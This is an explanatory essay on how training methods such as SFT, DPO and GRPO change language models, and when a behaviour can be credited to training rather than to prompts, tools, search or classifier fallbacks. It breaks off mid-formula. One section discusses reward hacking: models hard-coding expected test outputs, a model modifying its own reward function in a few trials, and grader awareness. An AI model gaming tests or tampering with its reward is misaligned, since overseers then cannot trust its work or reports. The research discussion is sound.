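# How training methods shape what an AI model can do, and when a behaviour can be credited to a method

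## What is a training method, and what does it act on?

A training method is a procedure for changing the numbers inside an AI model, called parameters or weights, so that the model's output changes. A large language model has billions of these numbers. Developers apply several methods to the same model one after another, each with its own data and settings. Afterwards, people tend to credit a skill or habit of the finished model to one method, saying, for example, that reinforcement learning taught it to reason or that preference training made it flatter its users. Such claims may be right, but the data, the model that training started from, the setup in which the model runs and how someone measured the trait can each produce the same observation. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of what the methods do.

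### Tokens and gradient steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

Training changes the probabilities by changing the parameters. A formula called the loss turns the model's output on a batch of text into a single number, lower for better output. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training software moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

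Suppose a model assigns the right next token a probability of 0.20. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. If a training step raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. A single step does very little, and training takes many of them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took 1,907,359 steps in its first training stage.

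### The usual order of stages

The Allen Institute is one of the few developers that publish what they do at each stage of training. Its Olmo 3 models make a good example because their data and intermediate versions are public too. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the 32-billion-parameter model was first pretrained to predict the next token in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training then used the same objective on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is called the base model.

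Three more stages turned the base model into one that reasons step by step before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.25 million example answers. Preference training then used a method called DPO to learn directly from 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) used a pool of roughly 100,000 prompts. The whole run took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, including about 47 days for the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that pretraining took 90 to 95% of the training computation for the earlier OLMo 2 base model, and mid-training took 5 to 10%.

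Training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the mid-training data, so their "base" model had already been trained on the kind of text that fine-tuning usually supplies. If a behaviour appears during RL, the model may have learned it in mid-training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being revised, illustrates what the later stages do by comparing two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. The other was Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training (the collective name for the stages after the base model). Both named George W. Bush. The base model continued the text as a document, running on into the governor of Florida, executive orders and scraps of calendar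 text. Tülu 3 answered the text as a question, giving the dates of both of Bush's terms and then stopping.

The order of the training stages isn't fixed either. Lambert traces how it changed from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to DeepSeek R1. InstructGPT's training began with SFT, followed by training a reward model on human preferences and then RL against that reward model. DeepSeek R1 went through a first round of fine-tuning, large-scale RL, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and then RL again. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models separately, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and distilling them into one final model, which learns from the specialists' feedback on its own attempts.

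### Fixed examples and the model's own attempts

SFT needs prompts x with example answers y. The loss for one example is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and p is the probability that the model assigns to token yₜ given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The loss adds up how improbable each token of the example answer was under the model, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce that total. Pretraining uses the same loss. Apart from the data, the main difference is that SFT usually leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

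RL starts from prompts without answers. The model writes an answer, a reward function r scores it, and training maximises

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward over the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model p₀, normally the model before RL. KL divergence, the measure of drift, is the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over answers sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the reference model gives two possible tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence at that point is 0.37. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. A large value keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one lets training change the model more to increase reward. Some versions of RL omit the penalty.

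Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the objectives of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in their simplest form. The SFT objective sums the model's log-probabilities over prompt–answer pairs from a dataset, while the RL objective averages rewards over answers sampled from the model. The dataset stays fixed during SFT, but the training text in RL changes as the model changes. Text that the model produces in its current state during training is called on-policy data. SFT can therefore push a model towards answers it would almost never write, while RL can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it.

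In practice, training can be more or less on-policy. Large systems generate text on some machines while updating the parameters on others. Lambert notes that recent results therefore tend to come from training on data generated by a slightly outdated version of the model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the RL algorithm GRPO, suggests that the origin of the training text matters by itself. It compares two runs that trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate correct answers and discarded wrong ones. One run took its answers from the initial model, while the other kept drawing fresh answers from the current model. They performed about equally early on, when the two sources hardly differed, but the run with fresh answers later scored clearly higher on two mathematics benchmarks. Both runs used imitation, so the gap points to the sampling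 and not to any difference between imitation and reward, though the test covered only one small model.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. For example, the model might write 8 complete attempts, or rollouts, at one mathematics problem. An automatic check gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in this example two attempts are correct.

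The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The gradient step weights every token by its attempt's advantage, so it raises the probabilities of the tokens in the two correct attempts and lowers those of the tokens in the six wrong ones. Because it doesn't score lines separately, a muddled line in a correct solution becomes more likely and a sound line in a failed one becomes less likely.

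A clipping rule limits how far training pushes each token's probability. It divides the token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling. Once this ratio has left a set band in the direction of the push, the token stops contributing to the update. In the training run that *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) documents, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.3.

If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At most, the KL penalty still pulls the model back towards the reference. Ettinger and colleagues therefore remove such groups from training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes in full, also keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong attempt. How much of a dataset a model can learn from therefore depends on how hard the problems are for that model.

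Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. With one correct attempt out of 8, the advantages become +2.65 for the correct attempt and −0.38 for the others. Lambert describes this as a bias towards problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division, but this weakens the signal from hard problems that only one attempt in the group solved. The advantages also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. With two correct attempts out of 8, dividing by 7 instead of 8 inside the formula, as statisticians often do for samples, changes the advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

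### What the name of a method leaves open

*DeepSeekMath* also offers a formula that covers SFT and RL together. In each method, the update is an average over text from some source, with a weight on each token's contribution. SFT uses a fixed set of examples and a weight of 1 for every token, while GRPO uses the model's own rollouts and weights that come mainly from the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* therefore splits a method into data source, reward function and algorithm.

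The common names refer to different parts of that split. RLHF and RLVR specify the source of the reward, which is a model of human preferences in RLHF and an automatic check in RLVR. GRPO is a rule for turning rewards into updates and works with either, so a single run can be both GRPO and RLVR. None of these names specifies the data, the starting model, the amount of computation or the numerical settings (hyperparameters). Here are two runs that are both called GRPO.

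| | *DeepSeekMath* | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, after SFT on 776,000 mathematics examples | 1.5 billion parameters, after SFT on 2,048 examples |
| Problems | about 144,000 school and competition questions | 1,024 arithmetic puzzles with relabelled numbers |
| Reward | learned reward model | check of the final answer |
| Rollouts per problem | 64 | 8 |
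| KL weight β | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

The second run also used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weight matrices. If one of these models showed a habit that the other lacked, the label "GRPO" could not explain the difference.

Methods called GRPO can use different formulas. DAPO removes the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit and averages the loss over all tokens in a group instead of attempt by attempt, yet many papers still count it as a form of GRPO. *OR Else* keeps GRPO's advantage calculation but replaces the clipped loss, treating the two as separate design choices. The size of a training "step" also varies between papers. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, one step is 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, so 410 steps produce 419,840 sampled answers.

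A comparison between training methods also depends on how much text each method trains on and which model it starts from. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that SFT and RL can train on the same problems but receive very different amounts of text. In its setup, RL generates 8 rollouts per problem, while SFT uses one correct answer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* lists the starting point, data, objective and optimizer separately for each training stage of OLMo 2 1B. Each stage starts from the output of the one before, so the effect of the last stage is always an effect on a model that the earlier stages prepared.

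### Capability, behaviour and pass@k

A behaviour is what a model does under stated conditions, such as how often it refuses a request or solves a problem at the first attempt with a given prompt. A capability is what the model can do under some suitable conditions, whether or not it usually does. Training can change a model's behaviour without changing its capabilities, and a single accuracy score cannot show whether the capabilities changed too.

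Pass@k gives a rough handle on the difference. It is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. For one problem with a chance p of success per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) provisionally treat a rise in pass@1 alone as a sharpening of what the model could already do, and a rise in pass@128 as a gain in capability. They count an attempt as correct only if its reasoning steps also match the known solution, so that lucky guesses don't inflate pass@128. Whether RL produces gains in capability is disputed.

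Models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@64 scores. Suppose a model scores 5% at pass@1 on a test. If it has a 5% chance of solving each problem, its pass@64 is 96%. If it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, its pass@64 is still 5%.

Putting the measured success rate straight into the pass@k formula gives estimates that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard remedy is to draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among the n contains at least one correct attempt. With 2 correct out of 8 and k = 4, this gives 0.79, against 0.68 from the simple formula. The attempts must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that evaluators violate this condition when they use the number of test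 cases for one program instead of the number of attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to training. For the problem with a 5% success rate, a GRPO group of 8 rollouts contains a correct attempt only 34% of the time, and the other 66% of the time the problem contributes nothing. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains a correct attempt 96% of the time. If two developers run the same algorithm on the same problems but use these different group sizes, the hard problems will contribute much less often in the run with smaller groups.

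## What comes from the trained parameters, and what is added when the model runs?

Four things determine the text a user gets from a language model: the trained parameters, the input, the rule for picking tokens and the software around the model. Training changes only the parameters. A developer can change the other three without any training, and users may mistake the result for a change in the model itself.

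Suppose the parameters and the input together give three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary sampling picks the first token 60% of the time, while a "greedy" rule picks it every time. Many services have a temperature setting T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The parameters are the same in all these cases. They also stay the same under power sampling, which favours answers with a high overall probability, and under forced openings, where someone supplies the first words of the model's answer.

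Human raters, a reward model or an automatic grader provide the reward that guides updates to the parameters during training, but the finished model normally runs without them. A developer can add a reward model back, for example by sampling ten answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. The reward model is then a runtime component, meaning something outside the main model's parameters that affects the output during use.

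Researchers can find out what a runtime component contributes by running the same parameters on the same inputs without it. Any behaviour that remains doesn't need the component. This test is simple for anyone who has the parameters, but outsiders can seldom run it on a commercial model.

### Did o1 search for its answers?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company reported that o1's performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking during use. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) reports that users paid for reasoning tokens they could not see, and that OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt. Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked from a graph, a price list and a few sample traces.

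Many people guessed that o1 ran an explicit search. Lambert, who also writes the newsletter Interconnects, described one version of this idea that month in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. At each reasoning step, o1 would generate several candidate continuations and rate them before going on. OpenAI could vary the number of candidates in its own tests, which would explain the graph of performance against thinking time. Generating extra candidates would also explain why OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for a model that Lambert thought was no larger than GPT-4o. An OpenAI representative had said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

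About three months later Lambert argued the opposite case in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. The graph could come from a model that writes each answer in a single pass:

1. Sample many answers to each test problem.
2. Sort the answers into bins by the number of tokens they used.
3. Work out the accuracy in each bin and plot it against length.

If longer attempts are right more often, the accuracy curve rises even when nobody has adjusted a setting and no search has taken place. The self-checking in o1's traces didn't require search either. When Lambert's team continued Tülu 3's reinforcement learning far longer than was useful, rewarding only outcomes, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

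Lambert's reconstruction shows that the graph isn't evidence for search, since the same graph would be expected with or without it. The reconstruction can't establish that o1 had no search component, which only OpenAI could check. The staff statement was the most direct evidence available, and it supported a single model. A reader commenting on Lambert's second post suggested that OpenAI could also have searched during training, rewritten the results as single chains of thought and trained the model on those. The finished model would then have benefited from search during training but would not search when it runs.

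### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, combined a trained network with a search, and its developers also measured the network on its own. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it and uses the estimate to update its evaluation of the moves that led there. In its first training run, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

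The developers trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, then entered it in a tournament with five seconds per move. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. That was slightly below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015, and well below AlphaGo Lee (3,739), which beat Lee Sedol in 2016. On this scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1. The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1, if the scale holds for gaps that large. The headline result, superhuman Go from reinforcement learning without human examples, depended on both the network and the search.

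Yet the 3,055 isn't what the network would have reached had there never been a search. Training minimised

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual winner z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and the last keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so each round of training adjusted the parameters to reproduce some of those improvements, and the next search started from a better network. Removing the search after training measures how much it adds during play, but measuring how much it contributed to training would require another network trained without it.

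### Add-ons, reasoning, prompts, tools and votes

For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes with W + BA. The numbers in A and B count as trained parameters, however few there are, because training produced them. They can be stored in a separate file, which makes LoRA look like a runtime component, but software can add BA to W either permanently or on every run, and the output is the same apart from rounding.

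A learned chain of thought is harder to classify. The habit of reasoning step by step lies in the parameters, but the steps themselves are text that becomes input for everything that follows, and a runtime setting often limits their length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model scored 98.3% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at low effort, using roughly 42,000 tokens per attempt, and 99.8% at medium effort and above, using up to about 100,000. The low-effort score left little room for improvement, so extra reasoning may well have a larger effect on other tests.

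System prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text, are added when the model runs, but their effects are easy to mistake for those of training. Anthropic found that its new model had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and planned to address the problem in training for future models. Users of the site who noticed the improvement might credit it to safety training, but a developer who ran the same parameters without that prompt could still see the problem.

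Tools can change which model looks better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Anthropic reports these scores:

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |

Mythos 5 scores 2.2 points higher than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, without tools and 0.2 points lower with them. The gain from a tool varies between models because it depends on what the parameters can already do and on how well training has prepared the model to use the tool. The difference between a model's scores with and without tools therefore measures what the tools contribute to that particular model.

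Voting over many samples needs no change to the parameters either. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of 3 independent answers is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right only about 15% of the time. Voting returns the model's most common answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is correct. Training the model to give the majority answer directly would move the effect of the vote into the parameters, much as AlphaGo Zero's training did with search.

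### When another model answers

The software around a model can also send a request to a different model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. The two have the same parameters but different safeguards. Anthropic explained at the launch that separate AI systems called classifiers screen Fable's requests for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

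Anthropic could run the parameters with and without these safeguards, so its results come close to the test described earlier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks run five times each, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, Opus took over for the rest of the task. If those trials had been a random sample and Opus had done as well on them as it did overall, Fable would have scored about 86.9%. The actual drop was larger, which could mean that the classifiers flagged tasks on which Opus was unusually weak, or that changing models partway through a task hurts performance. Some of the drop may also be noise, since one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the benchmark's maintainer ran it and 83% when Anthropic did.

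Independent testers couldn't make this comparison because they had no access to Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable first on its index with a score of 64.9, although about 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus. Anyone who read only the answers would credit Fable with Opus's work, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, recorded such switches in a separate log entry (DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*).

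If testers count every refusal by Fable as a failure, the score also depends on how often the classifier intervenes. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI got 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Mythos 5, which has the same parameters, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so the 55.56% mostly reflects how often the classifier intervened on science questions. Dropping the flagged questions also skews the score, because the remaining questions cover a different mix of subjects. The successor model had the same problem. In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave it 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallbacks and 79.03% with fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures.

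A model's score can also fall while its name stays the same. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5, then re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable's score on a software engineering test fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came in diagnosing faults from monitoring data, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on a test of professional-services work hardly changed. This fits Mercor's explanation that the classifier was sending harmless debugging requests to Opus. But Mercor compared two releases, not the same parameters with and without the classifier, so the parameters may also have changed.

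In these cases a careful tester could at least find the switch. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's original safeguard against using Fable to develop competing models covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and that Anthropic withdrew the policy after a backlash. In the revised *System Card*, Anthropic describes the original safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and says that a visible fallback has replaced it. A researcher who used the model under the original safeguard might reasonably have concluded that training had left it poor at AI research.

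### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

In a GRPO step, the reward only helps set the size and direction of the update, and the model doesn't receive it as input. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues from this kind of mechanism that reward changes a network but doesn't automatically become the network's goal. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. It defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

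Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought of doing so. Training that selects for high reward can also select for other things. If reward comes exactly when the robot reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Selection for high reward therefore doesn't show that the robot would seek reward itself.

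Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour that policy over time. Steven Byrnes replied that a system that already cares about the task might avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward. Christiano thought this would work only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden pointed to training on human feedback, where a model can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like.

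The disagreement depends largely on how often the behaviour that earns the most reward in training differs from doing the task as intended. If the two never differ, the updates can't favour pursuing one over the other. They regularly differ when human raters or imperfect graders assign the reward, and Christiano's argument has force in those cases. But the argument also requires training to find the reward-seeking policy, which isn't guaranteed just because that policy would score higher.

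A network can also learn to pursue reward while it runs. In a task with two levers, suppose the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and they occasionally swap roles. A network with no input that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after a swap, until further training changes its parameters. A network that receives its recent pulls and payouts as input, and is trained through many swaps, can learn to change levers after a run of misses. It can then do this with its parameters frozen. Each miss quadruples the odds that the levers have swapped, so if the chance of a swap was 1% to begin with, four misses in a row raise it to about 72%. The training algorithm doesn't contain this calculation, but the trained network can behave as if it were making it. This is a counterexample to any general claim that policy-gradient training cannot produce reward-seeking.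 It doesn't show that language models work this way, and they usually have no record of payouts in their input.

Turner distinguishes two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking", in a reply on the website TurnTrout to the many people who took later reports of it as a refutation of Turner. Turner uses "specification gaming" for finding an unintended solution to the task as specified, and reserves "reward optimization" for pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. A model that hard-codes a test's expected outputs instead of writing the program it was asked for is gaming the specification. As evidence that models seldom optimize reward in Turner's sense, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

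Turner also withdrew one of the original arguments, that a system would acquire other goals before it knew anything about reward. Language models already know the concept from pretraining when RL begins, so RL could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously. To count against this prediction, a model must both choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks and try to influence the reward signal itself. The second condition makes the prediction easier to defend than the 2022 claim, because a model could pursue reward without tampering with the signal.

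The model tampered in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which shows that tampering was rare in one setting but not why the model didn't tamper in the other trials. Its written reasoning wouldn't establish why either. As Turner notes, a model that writes about getting higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, treating reward as a means to something else, or actually valuing it. A better test would make the model choose between reward and completing the task in situations unlike those in training.

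Measurements inside the network are another kind of evidence. Anthropic reports that signs of Mythos 5 being aware of a grader increased during training and were weaker in deployment settings. Suppressing the internal activity linked to this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. So a model can keep some representation of the grader when the grader is no longer present, and that representation can affect what it writes. But a model could know about a grader and adjust to it without preferring reward to a finished task, and these measurements don't show whether Mythos 5 has that preference.

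## How much of a model do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change?

Comparing a model's parameters before and after a training stage shows how many weights changed. People might take a low count as a sign that the stage taught the model little and mostly brought out what it could already do. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for ten models and seven algorithms, including GRPO and DPO, which they class as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the stored weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights even after some 8,000 steps of RL straight from its base model. SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

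Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the runs, one with DPO and one with an algorithm called PRIME, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted runs ended with 94.0% and 90.5% of weights equal to those from the full runs, and their average test scores were slightly higher (41.9 against 40.3, and 72.2 against 69.8). This doesn't yet save compute, because finding the right subset took a full run first.

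The changed weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix at a similar density. The changes were also almost full rank, so a low-rank LoRA adapter could not reproduce them exactly.

### Small updates and rounding

Most developers run language models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the number, from 0.00012 near 0.02 to 0.0078 just above 1. Software rounds everything in between to the nearest value, so an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight usually leaves the weight unchanged.

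For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A single training step of 0.000001 does not change the stored weight, and it takes about 78 such steps in the same direction to change it. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. Half the actual gap between bf16 values near 0.02 is 0.000061, so a weight that starts exactly on one of those values needs about 61 steps.

Standard training keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights (fp32), where small steps add up until the rounded bf16 copy jumps to its next value. If the software updates the bf16 weights directly, it loses every step too small to change the rounded value, so the weight stays the same even after 78 such steps. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such runs need larger learning rates to compensate.

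For *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same, even though about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient. This is partly because Adam, the usual optimizer, typically takes steps about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is normally large enough to change only bf16 weights smaller than about 0.0008, and around 95 to 98% of the weights in these models were larger than that.

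Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats during a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of weights that changed from one update to the next depended almost entirely on the rounding:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| fp32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| fp16 (16 bits, finer spacing than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
| fp8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

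*AuroraRL* (2026) similarly reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter model, only 1.27% of the weights with a non-zero fp32 update had changed in bf16.

These figures are for single updates, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights at the start and end of whole runs. Over hundreds or thousands of steps, even very small updates would add up to a visible change if they all went in the same direction. The weights that look unchanged after a long run have probably received updates that largely cancelled out, leaving a small remainder that rounding turns into exactly zero. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken* to test whether rounding was hiding updates, and most of the apparent sparsity went away.

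Another problem with the original count is that it missed some real changes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but neighbouring bf16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to exact equality and found that RL left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, against 0.6 to 18.8% for SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models and reported higher shares of unchanged weights. It gave 77% for DeepScaleR, against 54% by the exact test, and 70% for DeepCoder, against 46%.

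RL still changes fewer stored weights than SFT in most of these comparisons, but this may have little to do with rewards. RL runs typically use lower learning rates because large steps easily destabilise them. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. The training text also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that few weights change mainly when the training text is close to what the model would write anyway. That is plausible, but some of their comparisons use models trained by other developers, and those runs may also have differed in learning rate.

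### Where the updates land

The location of the changed weights is less arbitrary than their number, which depends heavily on the number format. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In a middle layer, this ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns, and these stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place.

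Rounding explains part of this. The values a weight can be rounded to are closer together near zero, so small weights change visibly more often, and runs that share a starting model also share its small weights. But Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model also steers the updates. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength (its singular value decomposition). The "principal" weights are the entries that are largest in the sum of only the strongest patterns. RL changed these weights less often than expected by chance, which Zhu and colleagues call learning "off the principals". RL also left the strongest patterns nearly as they were, while SFT rotated them much more, even when the two methods produced similar mathematics scores.

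To test this explanation, researchers rotated or reordered parts of the matrices in two layers without changing the model's output, and then trained the model. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. So the location of the updates depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. Rounding could still be the reason, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

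Another experiment froze part of the model during training. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed an ordinary run and reached similar accuracy, while training only the principal half gave the worst results. Rounding may again have limited changes to the larger weights. It is well established that the location of the changes is stable, but the cause is less certain.

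Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models with a common starting point and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, so knowing the direction of one update would give almost no help in predicting the other. Merging two such models lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, while merging two SFT models raised it. The overlap in which weights change is therefore poor evidence that RL keeps finding one particular "reasoning circuit".

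### Thirteen trained numbers

A method can also train very few numbers and still move nearly every weight. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which computes each new weight matrix as

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

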